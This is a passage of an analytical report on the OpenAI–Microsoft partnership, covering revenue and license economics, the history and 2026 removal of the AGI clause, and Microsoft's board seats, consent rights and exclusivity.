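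None of it was license income in the usual sense, because Microsoft holds the license and would be the one paying any license fee. The closest measure of what the license earns for Microsoft is its sales to other customers of products that contain OpenAI's models, such as Copilot.

Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, gave an earlier total in a recorded deposition played at the trial. He said the company had recognized "$9.5B of total revenue life to date". *Jury is here. We are now finishing a video deposition from Friday* (2026), a short post from the live coverage, dates this figure to September 8, 2025, while GeekWire describes it as direct revenue through March 2025. Wetter may have given the deposition in September using a figure that ran to March. On either date, Microsoft took in more than twice as much from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 as it had over the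 whole partnership up to the date of Wetter's figure.

A much higher figure also circulated during the trial. The Information reported that Microsoft's OpenAI-related revenue exceeded $30 billion between 2023 and 2025, according to GeekWire. That total excludes the years before 2023, but it runs later than Wetter's, to the end of 2025, and includes Copilot sales, which Wetter's "direct" revenue apparently left out. The two figures are therefore compatible, but the difference between them doesn't measure the license's value, because Azure rentals also grew quickly in the later months of 2025.

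There is less evidence about costs, so it is harder to tell how much of this revenue is profit. Wetter testified that Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI would be "upwards of $100 billion" by June 2026, counting the investment, the data centers and the cost of hosting. Much of that money bought buildings and servers that will last for years and can serve other customers, so comparing it with the revenue so far makes the partnership look worse than it is. Prior (2026) notes in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that Microsoft does not disclose its profit margin on OpenAI's business. The gross margin of its whole cloud division fell to 66%, which Microsoft attributed partly to continued spending on AI infrastructure.

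Microsoft's return on its OpenAI shares is mostly unrealized. At the $852 billion valuation investors gave OpenAI in March 2026, a stake of about 25% would be worth roughly $213 billion, well above the $92 billion return Microsoft had targeted in early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). But in June 2026, Microsoft's balance sheet listed OpenAI and all other investments accounted for in the same way at a combined value of only $12.0 billion.

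Microsoft accounts for its OpenAI stake under the equity method, which companies use for investments they can influence but do not control. If OpenAI were a Microsoft subsidiary, its payments for Azure would cancel out as transfers within one group. Under the equity method, those payments count as revenue from a customer, and OpenAI's losses are recorded separately, below operating profit. Microsoft recorded net losses of $1.5 billion on its OpenAI investments in fiscal 2024 and $4.8 billion in fiscal 2025, then a net gain of $6.5 billion in fiscal 2026. The gain came mainly from dilution. As OpenAI restructured and raised new money, Microsoft's percentage stake shrank, but the assets behind its remaining stake grew. This raised Microsoft's reported income without bringing in any cash.

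Outsiders have used these entries to estimate OpenAI's losses. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* reported that Microsoft's results for the quarter to September 2025 seemed to imply an OpenAI loss of $11.5 billion. Such estimates are rough because Microsoft calculates its share from what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at book value, which may not match its percentage of the shares. Still, a loss anywhere near that size means OpenAI was paying for its computing with investors' money.

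This matters to Microsoft as well as to OpenAI. Microsoft's backlog of signed contracts rose from $392 billion to $625 billion in one quarter, according to a report on its results that Ammon News republished in January 2026. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the new total, or some $280 billion. At the pace of the September 2026 quarter, OpenAI would need more than six years to spend $250 billion at Microsoft, even if every dollar counted toward the commitment. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June 2026, equal to about three months of that year's revenue. Microsoft had booked this money as revenue but not yet received it. The debt isn't in itself a sign of trouble, because large customers often pay in arrears.

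Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, called this concentration an enormous risk. The 70% is an estimate, but it is consistent with Microsoft's own numbers. Microsoft told investors that its AI business had passed $37 billion a year in the quarter to March 2026, and $24.1 billion is 65% of that. The comparison isn't exact, because the $37 billion projects a recent pace over twelve months and the $24.1 billion is a year of actual sales. This dependence gives Microsoft a strong interest in keeping OpenAI solvent.

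### The revenue share after April 2026

Outsiders know the revenue share rate only from reporting. As of January 2026, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had publicly confirmed the 20% figure, according to Ammon News. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, an account of the trial in May, also describes an agreement that gives Microsoft 20% of OpenAI's revenue.

A license fee set as a share of revenue takes a larger share of what a lab has left after paying for computing. If a lab spends 60 cents on computing to earn a dollar from ChatGPT or a similar product, it has 40 cents left, and a 20% revenue share takes half of that before the lab has paid for research or training. Revenue shares are still common in licensing because they are easy to check. The two sides only have to agree on what the lab sold, whereas a share of profit would also require them to agree on which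 costs to count.

The revenue share also gives Microsoft a reason to want OpenAI to sell more, even when OpenAI's products compete with Microsoft's. In early 2023 Nadella texted Altman that "sooner is best" for offering paid ChatGPT subscriptions, and a couple of weeks later he asked how many people had signed up. Musk's lawyers used the messages to argue that Nadella had pushed the lab toward revenue. An investor with $10 billion at stake would probably have asked the same questions without a revenue share, so we can't tell from the messages how much difference the share made.

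OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms in April 2026. According to OpenAI, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, but the total is now capped and the payments no longer depend on how far OpenAI's technology has progressed. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. The announcement does not give the percentage, the cap or the list of sales that count.

It is hard to judge who got the better deal without knowing the size of the cap. If OpenAI's sales keep rising, a low cap could save it a great deal of money, because it would pay no share of the revenue it earns after reaching the cap. A high cap might not take effect before 2030. Microsoft's gain is more definite, because it keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and no longer pays a percentage of its sales for using them. However, the license is now non-exclusive, which makes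 it less valuable to Microsoft.

The license is odd because OpenAI, which owns the technology, pays Microsoft, the licensee, a share of its sales for the rest of the decade, and Microsoft pays no revenue share in return. This makes sense only as part of a larger exchange in which Microsoft paid in advance, by investing and building data centers when OpenAI needed both.

### Apple's license for Gemini

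Apple's agreement with Google is much closer to an ordinary sale. In January 2026 the two companies announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple would base the next generation of its own models on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The models would help run a new version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. The announcement did not include a price, but Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters.

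According to that report, the model would run on Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers that Apple controls, so Google would not receive users' requests. In the joint announcement, the companies also said that Apple's AI features would run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute, although they mentioned Google's cloud technology as well. A model can't run on Apple's servers unless its weights are there, so Apple probably receives more than API access. The contract, which neither company has published, determines whether Apple's engineers may examine or alter the weights.

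The announcement included no investment by Apple in Google. Google already has data centers and a profitable business to pay for them, so it can charge for the model without needing the license to attract an investor. The reported price may be higher or lower than what Google would get for Gemini alone, because the two companies have other business together. Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to evidence in a US antitrust case.

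Apple's fee of a billion dollars a year would cover only part of the cost of developing the model. According to FTC staff, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that training a model cost close to $1 billion, and he expected the cost to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. If Amodei was right, a year's fee would cover between a tenth and a fifth of one training run. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $13 billion on capital investments in one quarter of 2024, mostly for servers and data centers, so Google could presumably have trained Gemini without Apple's money.

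### Have license fees ever paid for frontier training?

There is no documented case of a lab paying to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, with license fees alone. OpenAI is the most likely candidate because it announced a plan to license its technology for this purpose, but its license fees seem to have been small compared with its costs.

The fees are secret, but a rough calculation suggests that they were small compared with OpenAI's computing bill. If about 70% of Microsoft's $37 billion AI business came from OpenAI, other customers accounted for about $11 billion a year. If Microsoft had paid OpenAI 20% of that $11 billion, including sales unrelated to OpenAI's models, the fees would have been $2.2 billion a year, less than 5% of the $50 billion that OpenAI expects to spend on computing in 2026. Microsoft's rate may have been higher, but even a 40% rate would have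 covered less than a tenth of the bill.

Licensing covers more of a lab's costs if it includes selling access to the general public. Like other licensees, companies that use a model through an API have permission to use technology the lab still owns. These companies and ChatGPT's subscribers supplied most of OpenAI's $13 billion of revenue in 2025, but the lab spent $34 billion that year. Brockman's 2019 plan, however, was supposed to avoid the work of selling to the public.

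There is better evidence that the license attracted investment. In 2022, Nadella complained in an email that Microsoft "will lose 4 bil next year!!!" on the partnership. According to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, he wanted a new agreement that would also give Microsoft the lab's know-how, and he wrote that spending so much without "control of destiny" made no sense. The largest round came the following year, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. In the email, Nadella treated access to the technology as something Microsoft needed in exchange for continuing to spend, which fits his later testimony that such access was central to the decision to invest.

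Part of Microsoft's $13 billion investment may have been a license fee under another name. If Microsoft would have paid less for the same shares without a license, the difference was really a payment for the technology, and so was any unusually large discount on computing. The size of that hidden fee is impossible to work out from public documents because Microsoft bought the shares, the license and the cloud business together. But even if the entire $13 billion had been a license fee, it wouldn't show that licensing can pay for frontier training by itself, because it would cover only about three months of OpenAI's computing at the rate the lab expects to spend in 2026.

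The money went much further at the beginning. OpenAI spent about $30 million on computing in 2017, so Microsoft's first $1 billion would have covered more than thirty years at that rate. Within six months of the 2019 deal, the two companies had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, according to GeekWire. Quartz reported that Nadella testified that Microsoft had backed the lab when other potential investors passed. The license was probably worth most to OpenAI then, because it gave Microsoft, which could use the technology, a reason to invest when purely financial investors had declined.

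## Why did the license stop at AGI, and why was that limit dropped?

OpenAI wanted its license to help pay for AGI without giving AGI to Microsoft. Microsoft could profit from earlier systems, but the most consequential one would stay under the nonprofit, which had promised to put humanity ahead of investors. The terms that set this limit became known as the AGI clause. In a 2023 passage quoted by the technology blog Fanatical Futurist (2023), OpenAI said that once the nonprofit's board decided the lab had attained AGI, such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft".

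The clause covered a gap in the cap on investors' returns. The cap limited what Microsoft could earn from its shares, but not what it could earn by selling computing power or building products on OpenAI's models. In 2019, Hood noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure than from any capped return, according to GeekWire. A license that included AGI could have made the cap nearly irrelevant.

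Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a 2023 joke by the financial columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence and the board cuts the investors "a check for their capped return" and says "bye". The investors have no legal recourse because they agreed to this. Levine was exaggerating, but the investors had signed roughly those terms.

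Unlike most licenses, which end on a date, one that ends at AGI needs a definition of AGI and someone to apply it. OpenAI had itself cast doubt on whether AGI would arrive at any particular moment. In a February 2023 post quoted by VentureBeat, it wrote that the first AGI "will be just a point along the continuum of intelligence". People could reasonably disagree by years about where that point falls, and OpenAI and Microsoft both had a stake in the answer. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* concluded that secret terms and huge sums made a contract dispute almost inevitable.

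The companies rewrote the clause several times before they dropped it.

| Agreement | Test for AGI | Who decided | What Microsoft stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Charter's definition | OpenAI's board, as OpenAI later described it | Rights to AGI |
| 2023 | Reportedly, the ability to earn about $100 billion | OpenAI's board, at least in part | Future models |
| October 2025 | Unpublished | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Exclusivity, the revenue share and research IP |
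| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing |

### The 2019 definition

The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is almost word for word the Charter's definition. The contract did not use Brockman's description from the 2019 announcement, of a system with world-expert mastery of many fields.

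The Charter's wording works as a statement of purpose but leaves a lot open for a contract. "Most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. A model that outperformed programmers, lawyers and accountants but couldn't do plumbing might qualify under one of these measures and not another. The wording also doesn't settle whether a system "outperforms" a person if its work is slightly worse but a hundred times cheaper.

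OpenAI said that its board, which had six members in November 2023, would determine when the lab had attained AGI. After that, Microsoft could have kept using the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025). Since AI models become outdated quickly, the later ones were worth much more to Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported that the company worried OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely.

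### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Documents that OpenAI gave to investors put those profits at about $100 billion.

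The $100 billion figure in the AGI test came from the cap on returns. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment, so if the two figures measure the same thing, most of the $100 billion was Microsoft's own return. According to GeekWire's report of the testimony, a footnote in the memo showed a 20% annual increase from 2025, which could roughly double the return within four years. If the AGI test rose with the cap, OpenAI would have needed systems capable of earning about $200 billion by the end of the decade to reach "AGI", whatever else those systems could do.

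This test had little to do with a system's capabilities. A model that outperformed people at most work would have stayed under license if price competition kept its profits low, while a less capable but very popular product might have passed. The test suited Microsoft because it tied the end of the license to the point when OpenAI could afford to pay investors in full. It also gave OpenAI some room to argue, because an "ability" to earn $100 billion is a forecast. Even while losing money, OpenAI could have claimed that its newest model had that ability.

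Reports differ on whether the profit test replaced the board's judgment. The Information's word "only" suggests that OpenAI had to meet the test to reach AGI under the contract. Ticong describes two separate triggers, a declaration by the board or a set level of profitability, either of which could have ended Microsoft's access to future models. If Ticong is right, the board could have declared AGI without any profits. Fortune's statement that OpenAI alone could decide fits Ticong's version better, but only the wording of the 2023 agreement could settle the matter.

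Accounts also conflict on whether Microsoft gained rights to AGI in 2023 or in 2025. The companies' statements support 2025. Ten months after the January 2023 investment, OpenAI still said publicly that its licenses to Microsoft covered only pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's summary of the October 2025 agreement says that Microsoft's rights to models and products were extended and "now includes models post-AGI", which would make no sense if Microsoft had already held those rights for two years. Nadella's testimony also places the change in the 2025 restructuring. Still, there is some truth in the earlier date. If the $100 billion test was binding, Microsoft would have kept its license to a system that met the Charter's definition of AGI until that system could also earn enough to pass the test. Microsoft may therefore have gained rights to AGI, in the ordinary sense of the word, in 2023.

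### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

In the complaint for his first lawsuit, filed in early 2024 and republished by HackerNoon, Musk argued that OpenAI had already "reached the threshold of AGI" and then restricted access to its technology for profit. His main example was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If GPT-4 was AGI, Microsoft had no right to use it, because its license covered only pre-AGI technology.

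The complaint relied on Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI, even though Microsoft had a strong financial interest in AGI not having arrived. But the words "yet still incomplete" weaken the claim considerably. GPT-4 mostly answered one prompt at a time and needed a person to check its work, so it was hardly "highly autonomous", and it did not outperform people at most paid work. Musk was also not a party to the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, and OpenAI's board had the power to decide whether a model met the definition of AGI. A court would have had to take that decision away from the board at his request.

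No court decided whether a particular model was AGI. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 and brought a new one in federal court that August. His *Second Amended Complaint Musk v. Altman* (2025) accused Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of turning a charity into "a fully for-profit subsidiary of Microsoft". At the 2026 trial, the jury had to consider whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and whether its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had made clear early on that she didn't want a debate over AI's dangers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. Musk said he would appeal.

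### The October 2025 agreement

By 2025 each company needed something from the other. Microsoft had built much of its AI business on models that OpenAI's board could in principle take away. Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and wanted assured access to the intellectual property, according to GeekWire. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reported that the lab would have lost as much as $10 billion if it had missed a year-end deadline. Microsoft approved the conversion, and OpenAI gave up most of what the AGI clause had protected.

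Under the new terms, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel had to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whatever the panel found. Those rights would include models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the announcement did not define. Microsoft's rights to research IP, the confidential methods behind the models, would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could still lose a lot of money at AGI, because AGI would also end the revenue share, the exclusivity of its license and Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API.

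The companies did not announce who would choose the panel, what test it would use or how long it could take. GeekWire wrote that the panel would have to make any declaration, but in OpenAI's summary the lab declares AGI first and the panel verifies it. Under OpenAI's version, the panel could stop the lab from declaring AGI too early but apparently could not act if the lab stayed silent. This solved Microsoft's problem of an early declaration, but it did not help members of the public who feared that OpenAI would build AGI and not admit it.

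The agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies. According to Ticong, the earlier contract had barred it from using OpenAI's research to build AGI by itself. The new agreement replaced that ban by making Microsoft's models "subject to compute thresholds" if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared it. The thresholds were much larger than the systems then used to train leading models. Ticong reads them as ceilings, meaning that Microsoft could build on OpenAI's work as long as it didn't train above a certain size.

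Microsoft had OpenAI's weights and code, knew many of its methods and owned enormous data centers. Without a ceiling of this kind, it might have used OpenAI's own techniques to train a bigger model than OpenAI could afford. Computing is also much easier to measure than intelligence. Data centers record which chips ran and for how long, so it would not take a panel of experts to decide whether Microsoft had exceeded the ceiling.

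The ceiling was probably looser than it sounds. The companies published no number, and training runs have kept growing. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas. Within a few years, ordinary training runs could reach a fixed limit that looked remote in October 2025, and better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing. The thresholds also applied only to models that used OpenAI's intellectual property. After years of working with OpenAI, Microsoft's engineers might struggle to tell which of their ideas came from the lab.

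The old ban had kept Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, partly out of the race to build AGI, and *OpenAI has an AGI problem* warned that lifting it would intensify the race. With the ban lifted, Microsoft had set out by June 2026 to prove that it could reach superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) on its own, according to *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026).

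### The end of the clause

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. The same day, it issued a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people that the October terms still held. According to OpenAI (2026), the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether the lab had reached it had not changed, and Microsoft's exclusive license and the revenue share remained in place. The companies had not published the October definition, so readers still did not know what it was.

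Two months after that reassurance, on April 27, the companies announced an amended agreement that does not mention AGI. Microsoft keeps its license to models and products through 2032, though no longer exclusively, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone. The phrase applies only to the payments, but the license now has a fixed end date too, and GeekWire reported that the companies had removed the clause that could have cut Microsoft off from future models. Brockman confirmed in September that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

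The announcement does not mention the October terms on compute thresholds or on safety guardrails for models built after AGI. Microsoft's rights to research IP were supposed to end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030. If the panel no longer exists, 2030 is presumably the end date, but neither company has said so.

Amazon was the immediate reason for reopening the deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI planned to sell its products through Amazon's cloud and that Microsoft thought this might break the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly worked out the changes themselves over a few weeks. Siegler, in *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence*, infers that Microsoft gave up exclusivity because OpenAI agreed to drop the clause. Neither company has described the bargain that way, but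 the inference is reasonable because Microsoft had few other reasons to help Amazon, the only company with a larger cloud business than its own.

The amendment also made the total OpenAI would pay more predictable. Under the October terms, the revenue share would have ended with a verified declaration of AGI, which could have come within a year or two, or never. The payments now stop in 2030 or when they reach a cap, which The Information put at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. At the reported rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of sales.

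*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), published on July 28, 2026, reported that the companies had revised their partnership "again", but it almost certainly describes the April amendment rather than a further change. The terms it lists are all April's, and it doesn't name a new agreement or give a date for one.

### Who gained from declaring AGI?

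In the early years, declaring AGI would have hurt OpenAI more than Microsoft. OpenAI could have withheld its next models, but its board would have been cutting off the money it needed to build anything further, because Microsoft supplied its computers and was its most likely source of the next billion dollars. While that was true, Microsoft had little reason to fear a declaration made for commercial advantage, though directors who put the mission first might still have made one.

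The threat became more believable as OpenAI found other investors and suppliers. Nadella had seen the danger by April 2022, when, according to GeekWire, he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for its personal computers' operating system in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. An AGI declaration could have suddenly put Microsoft in a position similar to IBM's.

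Microsoft had the opposite interest. Its license would last until AGI arrived, so it gained from any test for AGI that was hard to pass or slow to apply, such as the $100 billion threshold and the expert panel. Microsoft could also limit the harm from losing the license by depending less on OpenAI. By October 2025 it had added Anthropic's Claude models to its Office software, according to Ticong.

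A lot of money still depended on the panel's decision after the October agreement. Even at its 2025 level of sales, OpenAI would have saved about $2.6 billion in a year without the revenue share, and it would also have been free to license its models to Microsoft's competitors. But the compute thresholds applied only "prior to AGI being declared", so a declaration might have freed Microsoft to train larger models with OpenAI's techniques and become a stronger rival.

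There is no public record of OpenAI's board ever formally declaring AGI, and the clause was probably more useful to the lab as a threat. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, Microsoft had reason to make concessions to remove it. In October 2025 OpenAI weakened the clause in a deal that also secured Microsoft's approval for its restructuring. In April 2026 it gave up the rest of the clause and gained the freedom to sell on other clouds. Both trades made commercial sense, but OpenAI had justified the clause as a protection for humanity and exchanged it for commercial benefits.

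Four months later, OpenAI's president, Brockman, ended a briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term, but found OpenAI's flippant use of it disappointing and wrote that the declaration undercut the real work behind the model.

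Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared Brockman's claim that the "AGI era" had arrived with the Charter's definition of AGI, which was also the test in the 2019 contract. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark for performance on economically valuable work, would have been natural evidence for the claim, but TechRepublic noted in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* that the launch materials left it out. Under the October terms, OpenAI would have had to convince a panel before a declaration of AGI affected Microsoft's rights, whereas in September 2026 it could make the claim at a press briefing and let users decide.

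### Did the public lose a safeguard?

The best argument for the clause is that Microsoft, which had a duty to its shareholders, could fund OpenAI's research for years without gaining any right to AGI. The nonprofit's directors, who had no such duty, could decide what to do with AGI without being bound by Microsoft's license. They might have delayed its release or shared its benefits widely. The clause also gave them leverage when Microsoft wanted OpenAI to move faster, which could have helped the public even if they never declared AGI.

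But the clause only withheld technology from Microsoft. It did not make AGI safe or require OpenAI to share it, and only OpenAI could invoke it. It would also have taken effect very late. Microsoft would have kept the last model built before AGI, and if progress is as continuous as OpenAI described in 2023, that model might have been almost as powerful and dangerous as the one withheld. The profit test made this worse, because a system could cause great harm without ever being able to earn $100 billion.

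Because so much money depended on the word "AGI", both companies also had a reason to be less than candid about what their models could do. OpenAI could gain by exaggerating progress, and Microsoft by understating it. Governments and the public need honest accounts of AI's abilities, and those may be easier to get when no license depends on them. Brockman's announcement is a mixed example, since he was free to say what he thought but also had a product to sell.

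The clause's value as a safeguard also depended on who would own AGI once Microsoft was excluded. In 2019, the owner would have been a company controlled by a nonprofit, with a cap on investors' returns. The 2025 restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, GeekWire reported, and left the nonprofit with a minority of the shares. Excluding Microsoft from AGI after that would have helped OpenAI's other shareholders at least as much as it helped humanity, so little of the original safeguard remained by April 2026.

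The expert panel is a more serious loss. It was badly specified and could act only after OpenAI claimed to have reached AGI, but people outside the lab would have had to examine the evidence before that claim took effect. The companies could have kept the panel and separated it from the license and the payments, which would have reduced the pressure on its members from either company. The April announcement does not mention a replacement.

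## What say in the lab does a licensee get?

The AGI clause limited what Microsoft could take from OpenAI, but other terms gave Microsoft some influence over what OpenAI did. Throughout the trial, Musk's lawyers tried to challenge Nadella's claim that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control over the lab (Waters, 2026, *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*).

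A licensee can have three kinds of control over a lab. It may be able to command the lab, deciding which models it trains and who runs it. It may only be able to block what the lab proposes, such as a merger. Or it may have enough of the lab's technology and skills to do without the lab, so it can walk away from a dispute. Microsoft apparently never had the power to command OpenAI. It could block some important decisions, and since 2025 it has become better able to do without OpenAI's models.

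### The formal channels

A partner's influence usually comes from a handful of rights, which may be spread across the license, the investment agreement and the cloud contract.

| Right | What the partner can do | What the lab can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give its opinion before the lab decides | Ignore the opinion |
| Advance notice | Learn of a decision early enough to object or prepare | Go ahead anyway |
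| Consent | Refuse any decision on an agreed list | Decide everything else alone |
| Board seat | Vote on the lab's main decisions | Outvote a single director |
| Observer seat | Attend board meetings without a vote | Decide as its directors see fit |
| Embedded staff | Learn how the lab works from the inside | Keep its own managers in charge |
| Exclusivity | Stop the lab from dealing with rivals | Choose what to build |
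| Parity | Get new models as soon as anyone else, and equally good ones | Choose when to release them |
| Information | See technical details, sales figures and accounts | Withhold what the contract doesn't cover |

A right of consent is often stronger than a board seat. A single director can be outvoted, and directors owe legal duties to the organization they serve, even if an investor appointed them. An investor with a right of consent can usually refuse consent for its own commercial reasons.

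The best evidence on how common these rights are comes from the FTC staff study. In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to hand over their agreements and internal documents. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for research as well as for law enforcement. It asked each company to describe its "interaction with and influence over" its partner, including any part in decisions about products, prices and hiring. The companies supplied material on their three partnerships until September 2024, and the staff published their findings in January 2025.

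The published version leaves out much of the detail. The staff blacked out confidential passages and often wrote of "at least one" partnership without naming it, so it is hard to tell whether a particular right belonged to Microsoft, Amazon or Google. They also collected no information from companies outside the three partnerships, so the study can't show how unusual the terms were.

At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with the lab or advise it. At least one gave the company advance notice of important decisions, and one gave it input on a subject that the staff blacked out. The staff cautioned that the companies had used these rights to varying degrees, and that some rights could affect a lab's daily work more than others.

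Counting a partner's rights is therefore a poor way to measure its influence. A lab may ignore advice that its partner gives every week. It may also drop a plan because it expects the partner to object, so a partner can influence the lab without using any of its rights.

One cloud company listed the kinds of parity, or equal treatment, it had sought from a lab, including the timing of releases, features, prices, marketing and salespeople's pay. In at least one partnership, the lab had to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold through its own API, so it couldn't release a new model by itself first or attract customers by saving a better version for its API. Such a partner has no say in which model the lab builds, but it might delay a launch if its cloud isn't ready.

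### Board seats

Microsoft never used its 2019 right to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit board, according to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's decision *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The companies kept the right in their 2021 agreement but left it out of the 2023 one. Microsoft may have thought a seat wasn't worth the trouble, since its director would have owed a duty to a charity while working for one of the charity's largest suppliers. FTC staff noted that one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. This was Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest. If Microsoft never used its right, he cannot have been its appointee.

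After OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023 without consulting Microsoft, the company pushed for an observer seat on the board and got one that December. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024 in a letter that cited "significant progress" at OpenAI and called the seat no longer necessary, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). Regulators were probably another reason, because the CMA had opened its inquiry into the partnership in December 2023 and an observer seat made Microsoft look more like an owner.

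Microsoft probably lost little by giving up its observer seat, which carried no vote. According to the FTC staff, a company spokesperson said that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI, which planned regular meetings with its main partners. But an observer can hear directors argue and sense which way they are leaning, which a briefing may not reveal.

### "Major decisions"

Microsoft's most valuable formal right was a veto over major decisions at OpenAI, which it held as an investor and not through the board. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 listed "Major Decisions" that needed investors' approval, including changes to the company's structure, payments to its partners, and any merger or dissolution, GeekWire reported from the court filings. Approval required a majority of the investors, counted by how much money they had put in. Microsoft had put in 85% of the total,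 so it could give or withhold that approval however the other investors voted.

Investors often ask for this kind of protection because a company could otherwise take their money and then merge or restructure in a way that made their shares worthless. The protection did not let Microsoft choose OpenAI's research or its chief executive. Under the 2023 agreement, a company wholly owned by the nonprofit managed OpenAI's for-profit arm, and the CMA found that OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. The CMA described Microsoft's governance rights as generally limited to typical investor protections, although it redacted one further right.

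Microsoft's right of approval mattered once OpenAI needed to restructure. Microsoft's Michael Wetter said in his deposition that the company had "zero voting rights" and "no role" at OpenAI. But he also testified that its approval rights covered the conversion of OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, GeekWire reported. A financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the conversion, so Microsoft could block that funding too.

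A veto like this can give a partner influence beyond the decision it covers, because the partner can ask for something unrelated in return for its consent. OpenAI secured Microsoft's consent in the October 2025 agreement, which also extended Microsoft's license. Microsoft made concessions too, including giving up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts (the right to be offered them first). Microsoft would probably have had less bargaining power if OpenAI could have converted without its consent.

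At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers also brought out that Microsoft had a right to participate in "major decisions" that affected the commercialization of OpenAI's technology, according to Piedmont Exedra. This may be a different right from the one in the 2019 memo. The memo's examples are rare events, while decisions about commercialization could come up every month. "Participate" could mean that OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement before it sold a product in a new way, or only that it had to hear Microsoft's views first.

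### Exclusivity as a veto

The license and the cloud contract gave Microsoft other ways to block OpenAI. *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputed before the trial. Under the 2019 agreement that began the partnership, Microsoft had an exclusive license to commercialize one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make the model open source.

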